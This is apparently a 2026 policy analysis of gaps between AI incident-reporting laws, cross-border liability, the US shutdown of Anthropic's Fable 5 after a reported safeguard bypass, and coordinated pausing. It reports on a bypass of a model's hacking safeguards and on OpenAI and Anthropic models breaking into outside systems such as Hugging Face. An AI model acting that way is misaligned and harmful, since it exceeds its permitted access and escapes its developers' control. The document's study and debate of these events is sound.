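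Smaller companies are another weak point. *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (California Legislature, 2025) requires anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations to report critical incidents, but its fines apply only to developers with revenues above $500 million. New York's law has the same structure. A well-funded laboratory that had not yet sold much could train a frontier model, conceal an accident and face no fine under either law.

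The Chinese measures leave a different gap because they deal with cybersecurity. If a model helped someone make a chemical weapon without damaging any network or leaking any data, the measures might not require a report, although China has other rules for AI services. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) has the opposite gap. It covers harms to safety and rights but leaves out attacks in which outsiders compromise an AI system. A runaway agent that also leaks data belongs in both categories, so two offices could each examine only part of the incident.

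The first official to receive an incident report may also not pass it on. California's law lists the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies as possible recipients, but no foreign authority. New York's office may send reports to "other governmental entities", which might include foreign ones, but it has no duty to do so. Both states exempt the reports from public-records requests. They will publish anonymous summaries once a year, California from 2027 and New York from 2028, so the public might wait eleven months for a summary of the hospital accident. Confidentiality is useful because attackers could learn from a detailed report how to repeat the failure. But a hospital in Brazil that uses the same agent would depend on the developer to warn it.

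### Where laws could collide

Direct conflicts are more likely after the first report, when investigators ask for details. The final report under the Code of Practice should include the inputs that led to the failure. If those inputs are Chinese patients' records on a server in China, the developer may be legally barred from sending them. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. It is debatable whether the EU's AI Office counts as such a body. The Code lets developers remove information to comply with other EU laws, but makes no similar exception for Chinese law.

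The developer might be able to describe the inputs without sending them, or Chinese officials might approve the transfer. But approval would take time, and officials could refuse it because relations with Europe were bad that month. A Chinese developer with American users would have a similar problem if a state attorney general wanted more than a short description.

American law can also block European investigators. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to request information and access to models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. If an order like the one that barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's models in June 2026 were in force when European officials asked to examine a model, the developer would have to disobey either the US government or the Commission. A safety investigation could then become a dispute between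 allies.

Other apparent conflicts can be resolved by doing things in the right order. According to the law firm Freshfields, the EU's separate rules for high-risk systems, which now apply from December 2027, require a provider to inform the authorities before altering a system in ways that could affect a later investigation. If another country ordered an immediate repair, the provider could meet both requirements by notifying the European authorities first.

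Lawyers have studied similar problems among treaties. In 2006 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed *Fragmentation of International Law*, a study led by the jurist Martti Koskenniemi. It described fragmentation as a natural result of international law's growth into specialised fields such as trade and the environment. The study distinguished strict conflicts, in which a state can't obey both treaties, from looser ones, in which one treaty frustrates the purpose of another. It also listed principles for resolving conflicts. A specific rule usually prevails over a general one, a later rule can replace an earlier one, and a few rules, such as the ban on genocide, outrank all others. Where possible, judges should interpret treaties as consistent with each other.

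These methods are of limited use to a developer caught between governments. The AI duties in the hospital example come from domestic and EU law, and no court has authority over California, the EU and China together. Inside the United States, federal law can override state law, and California's law gives way where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. The United States, the EU and China would have to negotiate conflicts between their laws. The Commission's looser kind of conflict may also be the more common one for AI. A developer can satisfy both a secrecy law and a reporting law with a vague report, but the investigators still won't learn why the agent failed.

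### Harm with nobody to pay

A report to the authorities doesn't compensate an injured patient. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, New York's and Illinois's laws expressly rule out private lawsuits under their provisions. A victim therefore has to rely on other laws, which are mostly national. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) argues that such laws are poorly suited to harm that crosses borders.

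In one of Tran's examples, a South-East Asian company builds a medical chatbot on an open model from an American developer. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the local company is fairly clearly responsible, but the law hasn't settled whether the developer is. The victim also has to find out which country's courts can hear the case and whose law applies, then show how an opaque model produced the advice. Some of the same questions arose in practice in 2023, when an Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to a bribery scandal. The claim never went ahead.

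This gap affects safety as well as fairness. Suppose a precaution costs a developer $6 million and would prevent $10 million of harm, $4 million of it at home and $6 million abroad. If courts make the developer pay only for harm at home, it saves $2 million by skipping the precaution. If it had to pay for all the harm, it would save $4 million by taking the precaution.

Tran looks for solutions in industries that have faced similar problems, especially nuclear power. Under the Paris Convention of 1960, the operator of a nuclear plant is liable for an accident whether or not it was at fault, and victims claim from the operator rather than its many suppliers. Compensation comes in three layers, each used only after the previous one runs out: at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the national government and €300 million from the member states together.

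Separate rulebooks have also left gaps in nuclear law. Until the late 1980s, the Paris Convention and the similar Vienna Convention operated independently, so an accident in a member of one did not automatically create liability for damage in a member of the other. A 1988 joint protocol was meant to connect them, but some countries with nuclear plants, including China, stayed outside both conventions.

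For smaller and quicker claims, Tran points to the no-fault schemes that compensated people in poorer countries for injuries from Covid-19 vaccines. Victims did not have to prove that the manufacturer had made a mistake, and the schemes could operate even where courts were weak. A similar scheme would greatly help people harmed by a model whose workings nobody fully understands.

Both precedents have weaknesses when applied to AI. A nuclear plant has one obvious operator, usually a wealthy one, whereas an AI service may involve a developer, a cloud company and a start-up that adapted the model. If all claims went to the start-up, it might go bankrupt before paying them. If they all went to the developer, it would have to pay for uses it couldn't foresee. Public money is harder to justify for AI than for vaccines, which had a clearer public benefit. Taxpayers would cover the losses while companies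 kept the profits, and developers might take more risks.

Tran expects a workable system to combine liability without fault, pooled funds, rules that direct claims to particular companies, and risk-sharing between states. Tran deliberately does not design an institution to run it, and sees the rivalry between the United States and China as a major obstacle. A group of smaller states could start a fund without either country, but would have trouble collecting contributions from American and Chinese developers unless they made payment a condition of selling in their markets.

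### The case for many rulebooks

Some differences between laws may make people safer. *AI's greatest risk* (2025), a commentary in the Inquirer by an associate professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that a single framework for AI risk is neither achievable nor necessary. In its account, governments compete even over what counts as a risk. The American emphasis on frontier models makes Silicon Valley's companies indispensable to the solution, Europe's emphasis on ethics draws on its experience of regulating data, and China's description of safety as a global public good challenges Western dominance. The commentary recommends "competitive governance laboratories", in which different approaches can show their effectiveness in practice.

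Illinois's audits could serve as an experiment for other states, which can copy the requirement if auditors find serious faults that companies had missed, or avoid the expense if they find nothing useful. But comparing accident rates in states with and without audits won't show how well the audits work, because the same models serve people in Illinois and California, and any improvement will reach both. Experiments are also a poor way to learn about catastrophes, which are rare and may not leave time for a second attempt.

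Different national laws can also make it less likely that every country overlooks the same danger. Suppose any set of rules has a 30% chance of overlooking a particular danger. With a single global set, there is a 30% chance that everyone overlooks it. With three sets that fail independently, the chance that all three overlook it is only 2.7%, but the chance that at least one does is 66%.

Which figure matters depends on how the danger spreads. If a developer sells one model worldwide and repairs it for everyone once any regulator finds a fault, one good rulebook protects people everywhere and the 2.7% figure applies. The 66% figure applies if anyone can download a dangerous model released under the weakest rules, since one bad rulebook is then enough to expose people everywhere. Having several rulebooks also adds protection only to the extent that they differ. New York and Illinois copied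 California's definition of a critical incident, so all three share its weakness on stolen model weights. Europe's rules, which developed separately, cover stolen weights.

The World Internet Conference report, by contrast, favours a single global framework, but a figure it cites suggests that many problems are still local. The EU's cybersecurity agency recorded 11,079 attacks in the year to June 2024, of which only 322, or about 3%, affected several member states. However, this count covers cyberattacks in general, not just those involving AI, and a few cross-border attacks could do more damage than thousands of local ones.

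Cihon, Maas and Kemp weighed the same choice for international institutions in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance Be Centralised?* (2020). A central body would have more political power, save governments the cost of attending many separate forums and make it harder for them to pick the forum that suits them best. But it might be slow to form and slow to change, and it might have to weaken its rules to attract enough members. They concluded that a well-designed central body could be better than a fragmented system, but that a badly designed one might be worse if governments couldn't easily replace it.

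In *Global AI Governance* (2024), Roberts, Hine and colleagues thought rivalry between states and the weakness of existing institutions made a powerful new body unlikely, so they recommended strengthening and coordinating existing bodies. That is more realistic in the short term and preserves some of the insurance. It works less well for a danger that only a universal limit could prevent, because it doesn't bind governments that refuse to take part.

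### Which differences are dangerous

A difference between laws is dangerous when it leaves harmful conduct unregulated or keeps information from someone who could act on it. By that test, the gap between the 72-hour and 15-day reporting deadlines is mostly a nuisance, since the developer can send both reports on the same day. The audits and separate forms also mainly add cost, though that cost may be considerable for a developer that wants to enter a new market.

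The rules on stolen weights are more serious, because they could leave governments unaware that a dangerous model had reached people who would misuse it. The lack of liability abroad is also more serious, because it gives developers less reason to protect foreigners. Secrecy laws and export orders that block an investigation are probably the most dangerous of the direct conflicts, since they could stop engineers in other countries from learning how to prevent the same accident.

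According to the essay in *Qiushi*, incompatible disclosure rules slowed the response to software flaws in 2026. The hospital example suggests a more ordinary cause of delay, that the officials who receive a report have no duty to pass it on. New York's office and the EU's AI Office would reduce the danger more by agreeing to exchange serious incident reports within a day than by adopting a common deadline.

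## Did troubles spread from one domain to another in 2026?

In June 2026 an American security scare turned into a dispute with allies. That summer, the United States and China kept restricting each other's AI, and accidents at two American developers alarmed officials in the United States and abroad. All three episodes affected more than one domain, but that alone doesn't mean trouble in one caused trouble in another. The best evidence that it did comes from the reasons people gave at the time for their actions, though they may have chosen the reasons that suited them.

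### From a software bypass to a worldwide shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 went to a few trusted partners with fewer safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told the White House. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

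Everyone lost access because Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). American export law can treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that it is still debatable whether the law covers access to a model whose weights never leave the country. He also suggests that switching off the models for everyone may have served a political purpose. Even so, this is the best-documented link in the sequence, because the company explained its decision the same day.

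The link between the bypass and the order is also well supported, since both sides describe it. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that a senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort" after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate. It is less clear how dangerous the bypass was. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Nearly 80 security experts and executives asked the government to lift the restrictions because the restrictions took good tools away from defenders. The government acted on a feared harm, and there is no public evidence that an attacker had used the bypass.

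A dispute from earlier in the year may have made the government's response harsher. Anthropic had refused to lift its limits on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says no American company had received that label before. But the dispute can't be the whole explanation, because the government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 later that month.

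Rivalry with China probably contributed too. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, writes that officials suspected that people in China could use advanced American models against American infrastructure. That connects the order to the AI race, but a government with no rival would still have reason to worry about criminals using the same bypass.

The government began easing its order on 26 June by letting Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of American companies and agencies. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it blocked harmless requests more often too. The company promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to work with government testers, and computing power for research. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

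### Allies' alarm

European officials reacted within two days. On 14 June the European Commission warned that measures against AI risks should not discriminate against partners. The next day Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" and called for faster action to reduce dependence on foreign technology, according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country that relies on others for technology could be "unplugged overnight". The Edge Singapore reported that Alexandra Geese, a German member of the European Parliament, said the ban showed that Washington saw Europe as an enemy.

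The cut-off reportedly extended to Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, America's partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Digital Watch's *Anthropic AI restrictions reignite debate over AI sovereignty* says it also affected Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic had worked with the institute to test Fable 5's safeguards before the release. The order was meant to improve security, but it interrupted work that could have helped. This is the clearest example in the episode of one harm producing another.

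Allies had another reason to feel badly treated. On 5 June President Trump issued a national security memorandum meant to ensure that no supplier could disable AI that American forces depend on. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that a week later his administration made Anthropic disable AI that allied governments were using.

These officials named the order when they complained, so it clearly caused much of the alarm, but it didn't create their wish for independence. Fortune (2026) lists several earlier moves, including the European Parliament's replacement of Google's search engine with a French one, and decisions in Germany, France and the Netherlands to take Microsoft off public-sector systems. The Commission had proposed a package of "technological sovereignty" measures on 3 June, nine days before the order. Canada published a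 national AI strategy with a similar aim in the same week as the order, and must have drafted it earlier. *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models* (Kerry, 2026) counts about 135 publicly funded projects in 2026, across 46 countries, to build national AI capabilities.

Mythos had already caused friction. In April, Anthropic's first version found vulnerabilities in systems that European banks and governments used, but no European institution could see the findings. Euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank asked for access. After weeks of negotiation, Anthropic offered it to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, in early June, but the order cancelled the offer within days.

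### What allied governments did

On 16 June the French prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced that France would adopt an AI model based on technology from Mistral, a French developer (Kim (2026), in *Mythos Export Controls?*). The same month, France's domestic intelligence agency said it was replacing the American data company Palantir with a French supplier. Both steps went further than complaints, but four days is very little time for a government to choose an AI supplier, so the order may have affected the timing of Lecornu's announcement more than the decision behind it.

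The EU, meanwhile, moved closer to Washington. Its member states had approved joining Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative, on 3 June, Agence Europe reported in *Member States approve EU participation in US ‘Pax silica’ initiative* (2026). The EU joined on 23 June, while the order was still in force, though member states could have postponed the signing in protest. That month, the Council of the EU also gave final approval to a trade deal with the United States, according to SEMI Europe's *EU Policy Brief* (2026).

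The EU got part of what it wanted. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, reports that France dropped its objections to Pax Silica after informal assurances that members wouldn't have to copy American export controls on chips. But Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital policy official, did not get his main request, guaranteed future access to American chips and models. On 24 June he warned that American limits on frontier models could harden Europe's position (Dinzeo, 2026, *EU tech head pitches digital sovereignty as allied interdependence, not US break*).

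Austria suggested that the EU explore hosting Anthropic, which would have been a way to keep an American supplier rather than replace one. On 7 July the Commission published an AI and cybersecurity plan. According to Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026), the plan consisted mostly of recommendations and relied on negotiated access to American models.

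The most substantial step towards independence came on 17 July, when the Franco-German Ministerial Council (2026) agreed to set up "in the very short term" the bodies that would run a European Frontier AI initiative. It expected a third country to join by the end of the summer. The two governments wanted more computing power, research and investment, and much less dependence on suppliers outside Europe. They also agreed that their AI safety institutes would share expertise, which could make European testers less dependent on American ones. But the council's passage on digital sovereignty doesn't mention the American order, and traces the two countries' cooperation to a summit in Berlin in November 2025.

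By 10 September ENISA was testing Mythos 5 alongside OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* (2026)). It had waited three months for access to Mythos 5 and still lacked the newer Mythos 5.1 (Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*). The order lasted less than three weeks, so it can't directly explain the whole delay. But after the government lifted it, Anthropic was still coordinating with officials over which foreign partners could use Mythos.

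### Why a short ban can have lasting effects

A government that has seen one shutdown may expect another. Suppose an American model is worth 100 points a year to a European hospital system and a European model is worth 90, but suddenly losing the American model would do 150 points of harm. If officials think there is a 5% chance of losing it in a given year, the American model is worth 92.5 on average and they choose it. If a ban raises their estimate to 10%, the American model's value falls to 85 and they switch, even though the ban is over.

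The result depends on how good the alternative is. If the European model were worth only 70, officials would keep the American one unless they put the chance of losing it above 20%. Mistral's models lag behind American ones, and by one estimate Europe has less than 5% of the world's AI infrastructure, so many governments are probably in this position. That would explain why they spoke of independence in June but were still seeking American models in September.

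Kerry expects the distrust to last. He was acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance led Europeans to look for alternatives to American technology. The Obama administration declassified documents and added safeguards, but the EU's highest court still struck down two agreements on transferring data to the United States. But Reiners thinks the fear of an American "kill switch" is exaggerated. He thinks the White House reacted hastily to a reported bypass and has less self-destructive ways to pressure allies than shutting down its own companies' services.

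Reiners reported that by October the EU and Canada were looking to join forces to strengthen their bargaining power and explore alternatives to American AI. Some political effects had outlasted the shutdown. They were still modest, but a better European model or a second ban could make them much larger.

### Chips, copying and open-weight models

The dispute between the United States and China has more steps, and it is harder to tell which were responses to earlier ones. It concerns American limits on chip exports, Chinese companies' alleged copying of American models, and Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) covers the events of the summer, and MacCarthy covers those up to mid-July.

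| Date | Measure | Apparent reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China | To keep its lead in AI |
| After October 2022 | China supports its own chip suppliers | The American restrictions, according to Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society |
| December 2025 | The United States announces that it will allow sales of H200 chips | Fear of losing the Chinese market to Huawei, according to Reiners |
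| After December 2025 | Beijing turns down the chips | To protect Chinese chipmakers, according to Graylin |
| June 2026 | China tightens exports of gallium and germanium, metals used in chips | Unclear |
| By mid-July 2026 | China tells users to remove Anthropic's models | Alleged flaws that allow American surveillance |
| By mid-July 2026 | The State Department tells embassies to warn about Chinese models | Alleged dangers of using them |
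| After Kimi K3's release in July 2026 | White House officials publicly accuse Chinese companies of copying | Alleged copying of American models |
| September 2026 | The United States issues a cybersecurity warning about copying | Alleged copying of American models |

The table contains little clear feedback, although it looks like steady retaliation. The clearest example of feedback is the American decision on H200 chips. Washington restricted chips, China built up its own suppliers, and Washington then loosened the same restrictions because officials feared that continuing them would help Huawei. That fear may not have been the only reason, since Nvidia had a commercial interest in selling the chips.

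Some steps in a possible cycle of escalation between the United States and China have happened, but the evidence linking them is patchy. In this cycle, a shortage of chips would give Chinese developers a reason to copy American models. Americans would accuse them of theft and restrict access, and China would respond by avoiding American products and investing more in its own. The resulting Chinese models would then persuade Washington to tighten its controls again. But copying also saves money, so Chinese companies might do it even if they had all the chips they wanted. And when Chinese authorities told people to remove Anthropic's models, they cited surveillance, not the accusations of copying.

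Some of the measures may also have a common cause. MacCarthy reports that China is moving towards keeping its most capable models closed and limiting them to approved users, because its leaders fear that Americans could use them to attack Chinese networks. American officials had a similar fear about Chinese access to American models. If both governments fear models that are better at hacking, both may restrict them at about the same time without either retaliating against the other.

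### Why the dispute hasn't grown faster

A loop of this kind grows only if responses tend to be stronger than the measures that provoked them. If the first measure has a strength of 100, the fifth response has a strength of 249 if each response is 20% stronger than the last, and 33 if each is 20% weaker. Nobody can measure trade restrictions this precisely, but there is some evidence that commercial interests have weakened the American response.

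An industry analyst cited by MacCarthy says Chinese open-weight models account for more than a third of business use through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. Airbnb reportedly uses one for customer service, and the coding company Cursor and the delivery company DoorDash also use Chinese models. A ban would therefore hurt American firms. The Trump administration reportedly considered acting against these models after the release of Kimi K3, but American technology companies objected. The Center for American Progress found that, as of September, Washington had taken no steps against them and had exempted them from its voluntary testing framework. American officials had restricted Anthropic's models more severely than Chinese models that anyone could download.

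Pressure for tighter rules continued. Two House committees were investigating the risks of Chinese models, and some state attorneys general wanted Congress to ban those models from government devices. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2026) reports that, even after the return of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, lawmakers and regulators were considering export controls and licences to keep the most capable American models from China.

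The June order may have made the dispute harder for Washington to win. MacCarthy argues that the United States will struggle to persuade other countries to give up Chinese models when American ones might become unavailable overnight. Open-weight models avoid this risk, because a country that has downloaded one can keep running it whatever Beijing or Washington decides. Reiners also thinks that cheap, capable Chinese models may tempt Europeans. These are mostly predictions so far, and European governments were becoming more suspicious of China in 2026. In October, French and German leaders were pushing for a trade tool that could close whole markets to Chinese goods.

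The chip dispute and the measures against models therefore seem to have reinforced each other somewhat, but the ongoing quarrel was not clearly accelerating. Relations worsened in some respects, but the two governments kept talking, and in November they agreed to create a direct channel for AI incidents.

### The July break-ins

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI models they were developing had broken into other organisations' computer systems. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, had revealed on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it earlier that week, and the agent turned out to be OpenAI's. The bypass that worried officials in June had not involved a real intrusion.

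Both companies paused training on new models, then largely restarted it after strengthening their internal safeguards. OpenAI began a review with outside advisers and promised to publish its findings. At a press event on 23 July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions because the company was still investigating, according to Fortune (2026). The link between the break-ins and the pauses is convincing, because a company that has just lost control of a model has an immediate reason to stop and check its safeguards.

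OpenAI went further in the third week of August, when it said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. Reuters' *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) connects the slowdown to the attack, which had surprised company officials. But OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public and facing questions from state officials, so it had other reasons to show it was being careful.

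Those questions had begun by 4 August. Fifteen state attorneys general, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the intrusion (MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026)). On 24 August Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, announced a subpoena and accused the company of a "complete lack of oversight" (Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026)). Marshall gave the attack on Hugging Face as his reason, so a security failure led to legal action. A subpoena is the start of an investigation and doesn't show that OpenAI broke any law.

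It is less clear whether the trouble spread to the federal government. Some members of Congress demanded hearings, but in September the Center for American Progress could not tell whether any federal agency was investigating.

More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for a way to pace frontier development, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The Center for American Progress attributes the letter broadly to worries about how fast AI is advancing. Many of these employees would have had such worries even without the break-ins. The break-ins probably made the letter more persuasive to outsiders, but there is little evidence that they caused it.

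### Attention from diplomats

The Center for American Progress believes the shock of the break-ins helped persuade American and Chinese leaders to discuss AI. It recommended that American officials brief their Chinese counterparts on the Hugging Face attack and answer their questions. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who directs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, thinks openly showing what went wrong could greatly influence China.

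But the break-ins can't have led to the talks between the US and China. Trump and Xi had met in May, and American and Chinese officials were preparing to follow up on AI. MacCarthy was discussing the planned talks on 14 July, two days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. At most, the break-ins changed the agenda or made the talks seem more urgent.

There are signs that troubles spread from one domain to another in 2026. Before the talks in September, the US government reportedly wanted to discuss monitoring cyberattacks by AI and asking American and Chinese laboratories to share information that could prevent them. The July incidents could well have prompted this interest, but so could the earlier alarm over Mythos. The interest did not extend to a pause, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected on 8 September, arguing that China wouldn't join one.

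The incident channel set up in November is the most useful cooperation that followed. It is meant for accidents like the one in July, but Bessent has also credited Chinese alarm about the data that Kimi sent to Anthropic. The break-ins may have contributed, but nobody involved has shown that the two governments would not have agreed without them.

### Strained alliances and new cooperation

| Trigger | Link | Outcome | Strength of evidence |
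|---|---|---|---|
| Reported bypass of Fable 5's safeguards | A ban on foreigners led to a shutdown for everyone | Strained alliances and more interest in European AI, but continued reliance on American models | Strong for the shutdown and the alarm; weak for lasting changes in policy |
| Chip controls, alleged copying and Chinese open-weight models | Each government restricted technology that might help the other | More restrictions, but also looser chip controls and no American ban on Chinese open-weight models | Moderate for some responses; weak for a growing loop |
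| Break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models | Companies and officials responded to a visible failure | Temporary pauses, state investigations and possibly more urgent talks with China | Strong for the investigations; moderate for the pauses; weak for the talks |

The shutdown in June did more damage to alliances than the break-ins in July, even though nobody had shown that the bypass caused any harm. Washington had singled out foreigners, and allied officials could not easily fix the problem themselves. The break-ins gave officials in many places a shared interest in preventing another. The best-known victim was also a private company. If the agent had broken into a Chinese government network instead, Beijing might have suspected an American attack rather than an accident.

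The break-ins also fit the definition of a cascade less well than the shutdown does. State investigations and pauses in training spread the consequences of a security failure into law and business, but they may make further failures less likely if the companies keep their new safeguards after the investigators lose interest.

The June order also led to some cooperation. Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to judge how serious a bypass is. Their proposal considers how much ability an attacker gains from the bypass, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find. If Anthropic's account of the Amazon finding is right, that bypass would be minor by these measures, since weaker models could do the same work. A shared scale might have helped officials and the company agree on that before Friday evening, but not if they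 disagreed about the facts.

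## Could agreed restraint break the chain?

A country or company that slows down alone risks falling behind, so most proposals for restraint involve rivals slowing down together. In 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked for the means for such a joint slowdown, and the American and Chinese governments opened talks on AI risks. So far, neither the request nor the talks have limited what anyone may build.

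### What an agreement would have to settle

Coordinated pacing could begin with a few American companies, with the United States and China, or with every country with enough chips to affect the pace of AI development. A small group can agree more quickly, but outsiders can catch up with it sooner.

The members then have to choose what to limit. A rule about releases would be easy to enforce, because customers notice when a new model comes out, but it would miss models that companies keep for their own use. One of the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July was a research prototype the company said it had never meant to release, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. A limit on the computing power used in training would cover unreleased models too.

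An agreement that starts only when AI becomes dangerous needs a trigger that everyone recognises. Several outside experts told Fortune that the July break-in may have crossed the level at which OpenAI had pledged to pause, but OpenAI hadn't confirmed it. If a company and outside experts can disagree about a threshold the company wrote, two rival governments will probably find it even harder to agree that one has been crossed. A fixed date or a limit on the size of training runs would be a much clearer trigger but a worse guide to danger.

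Ending a pause may be as difficult as starting one. The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, from the campaign group Future of Life Institute, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. Scientists could disagree about its safety for decades, while chips accumulated. If the supply of chips doubled every year of a three-year pause, developers would return to work with eight times as much computing power and could make a sudden jump, so an agreement would need to lift its limits gradually.

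### The employees' letter

Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies published "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026. They wrote that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control it, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

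The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures a day later. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. By one count on the first evening, about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and DeepMind. Hardly anyone at Elon Musk's AI company had signed. The letter is good evidence that many senior researchers are worried, but it doesn't show what most employees think.

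Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. Anthropic said its own research on self-improving AI pointed to the need for such tools. OpenAI said that "at some point in the future" AI might accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and offered to contribute to work led by the US government. The day after the letter came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had discussed the "need" to slow development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

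Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt work on superintelligence, thought the letter played down the danger. He objected especially to the suggestion that security measures and oversight could contain self-improving machines. Others called the letter naive about China, or an attempt by leading companies to shape regulation in their own favour. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, adds the complaint that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that companies could stop themselves. A company can stop its own work, but it can't inspect a competitor's data centres or negotiate with Beijing.

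### When a pause serves self-interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* whether a selfish state could ever want a moratorium on superintelligence. Two of the seven contributors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium.

In the model, two states each choose to pause or to race. A state that wins the race safely scores 1, and its rival scores 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. If the winner loses control of its system, both states score −*C*, so a *C* of 3 means that the disaster is three times as bad as a safe win is good. A winner that paused has no chance of disaster, while a winner that raced has a 15% chance. Racing adds 0.15 to a state's lead, and its chance of winning is then 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−lead ÷ *σ*)), where *σ* measures uncertainty about the technology.

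This example has two equal states, with *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1 and *C* = 3. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, so pausing is worth 0.5 to each. A state that races alone wins 82% of the time, and its win is worth an average of 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 3 = 0.4. Racing alone is therefore worth 0.82 × 0.4, or about 0.33. The same method gives the other scores.

| One state's average score | Rival pauses | Rival races |
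|---|---:|---:|
| It pauses | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| It races | 0.33 | −0.03 |

Each state does best to copy the other. If it is unsure what its rival will do, pausing is better when it thinks there is at least a 48% chance that the rival will pause too. If *C* were 5, a 20% chance would be enough, so a state that fears disaster more needs less confidence that its rival will pause.

For two equal states, the paper's formulas imply that when *C* is below about 1.6, each state races whatever the other does, even though both would be better off pausing. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each state is better off keeping to a moratorium if the other does. Above 8.9, a state should pause even if its rival races. Greater uncertainty makes restraint easier because a sprint is then less likely to decide the winner. Doubling *σ* to 0.2 lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2.

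A gap between the states makes restraint harder for the one behind. If one state leads by 0.2 and the other numbers stay the same, the leader should pause whatever its rival does. The follower should race, because racing is worth 0.15 and a joint pause only 0.12. But if the loser could keep 30% of the prize (*W* = 0.7), a joint pause would be worth 0.38 to the follower and racing 0.34, so it would pause. An American offer to share the benefits of AI might therefore persuade China more than another warning about the danger.

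Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves out domestic politics, a third competitor and the possibility that the loser keeps building. The model also assumes that a pause makes AI completely safe. If researchers used the time badly, the top left cell would be worth less than 0.5. Finally, the model assumes that each state can choose to pause, but it doesn't cover how the other state would verify the pause.

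The paper also argues that governments have begun to take the danger more seriously. It cites the first AI safety summit in 2023, new safety institutes in several countries and President Biden's order that developers share test results. But President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

### A draft treaty

In November 2025, MIRI published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a detailed proposal for a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while letting people go on using existing AI. The two countries would be the first members of an executive council, and each could use its own intelligence agencies to check compliance.

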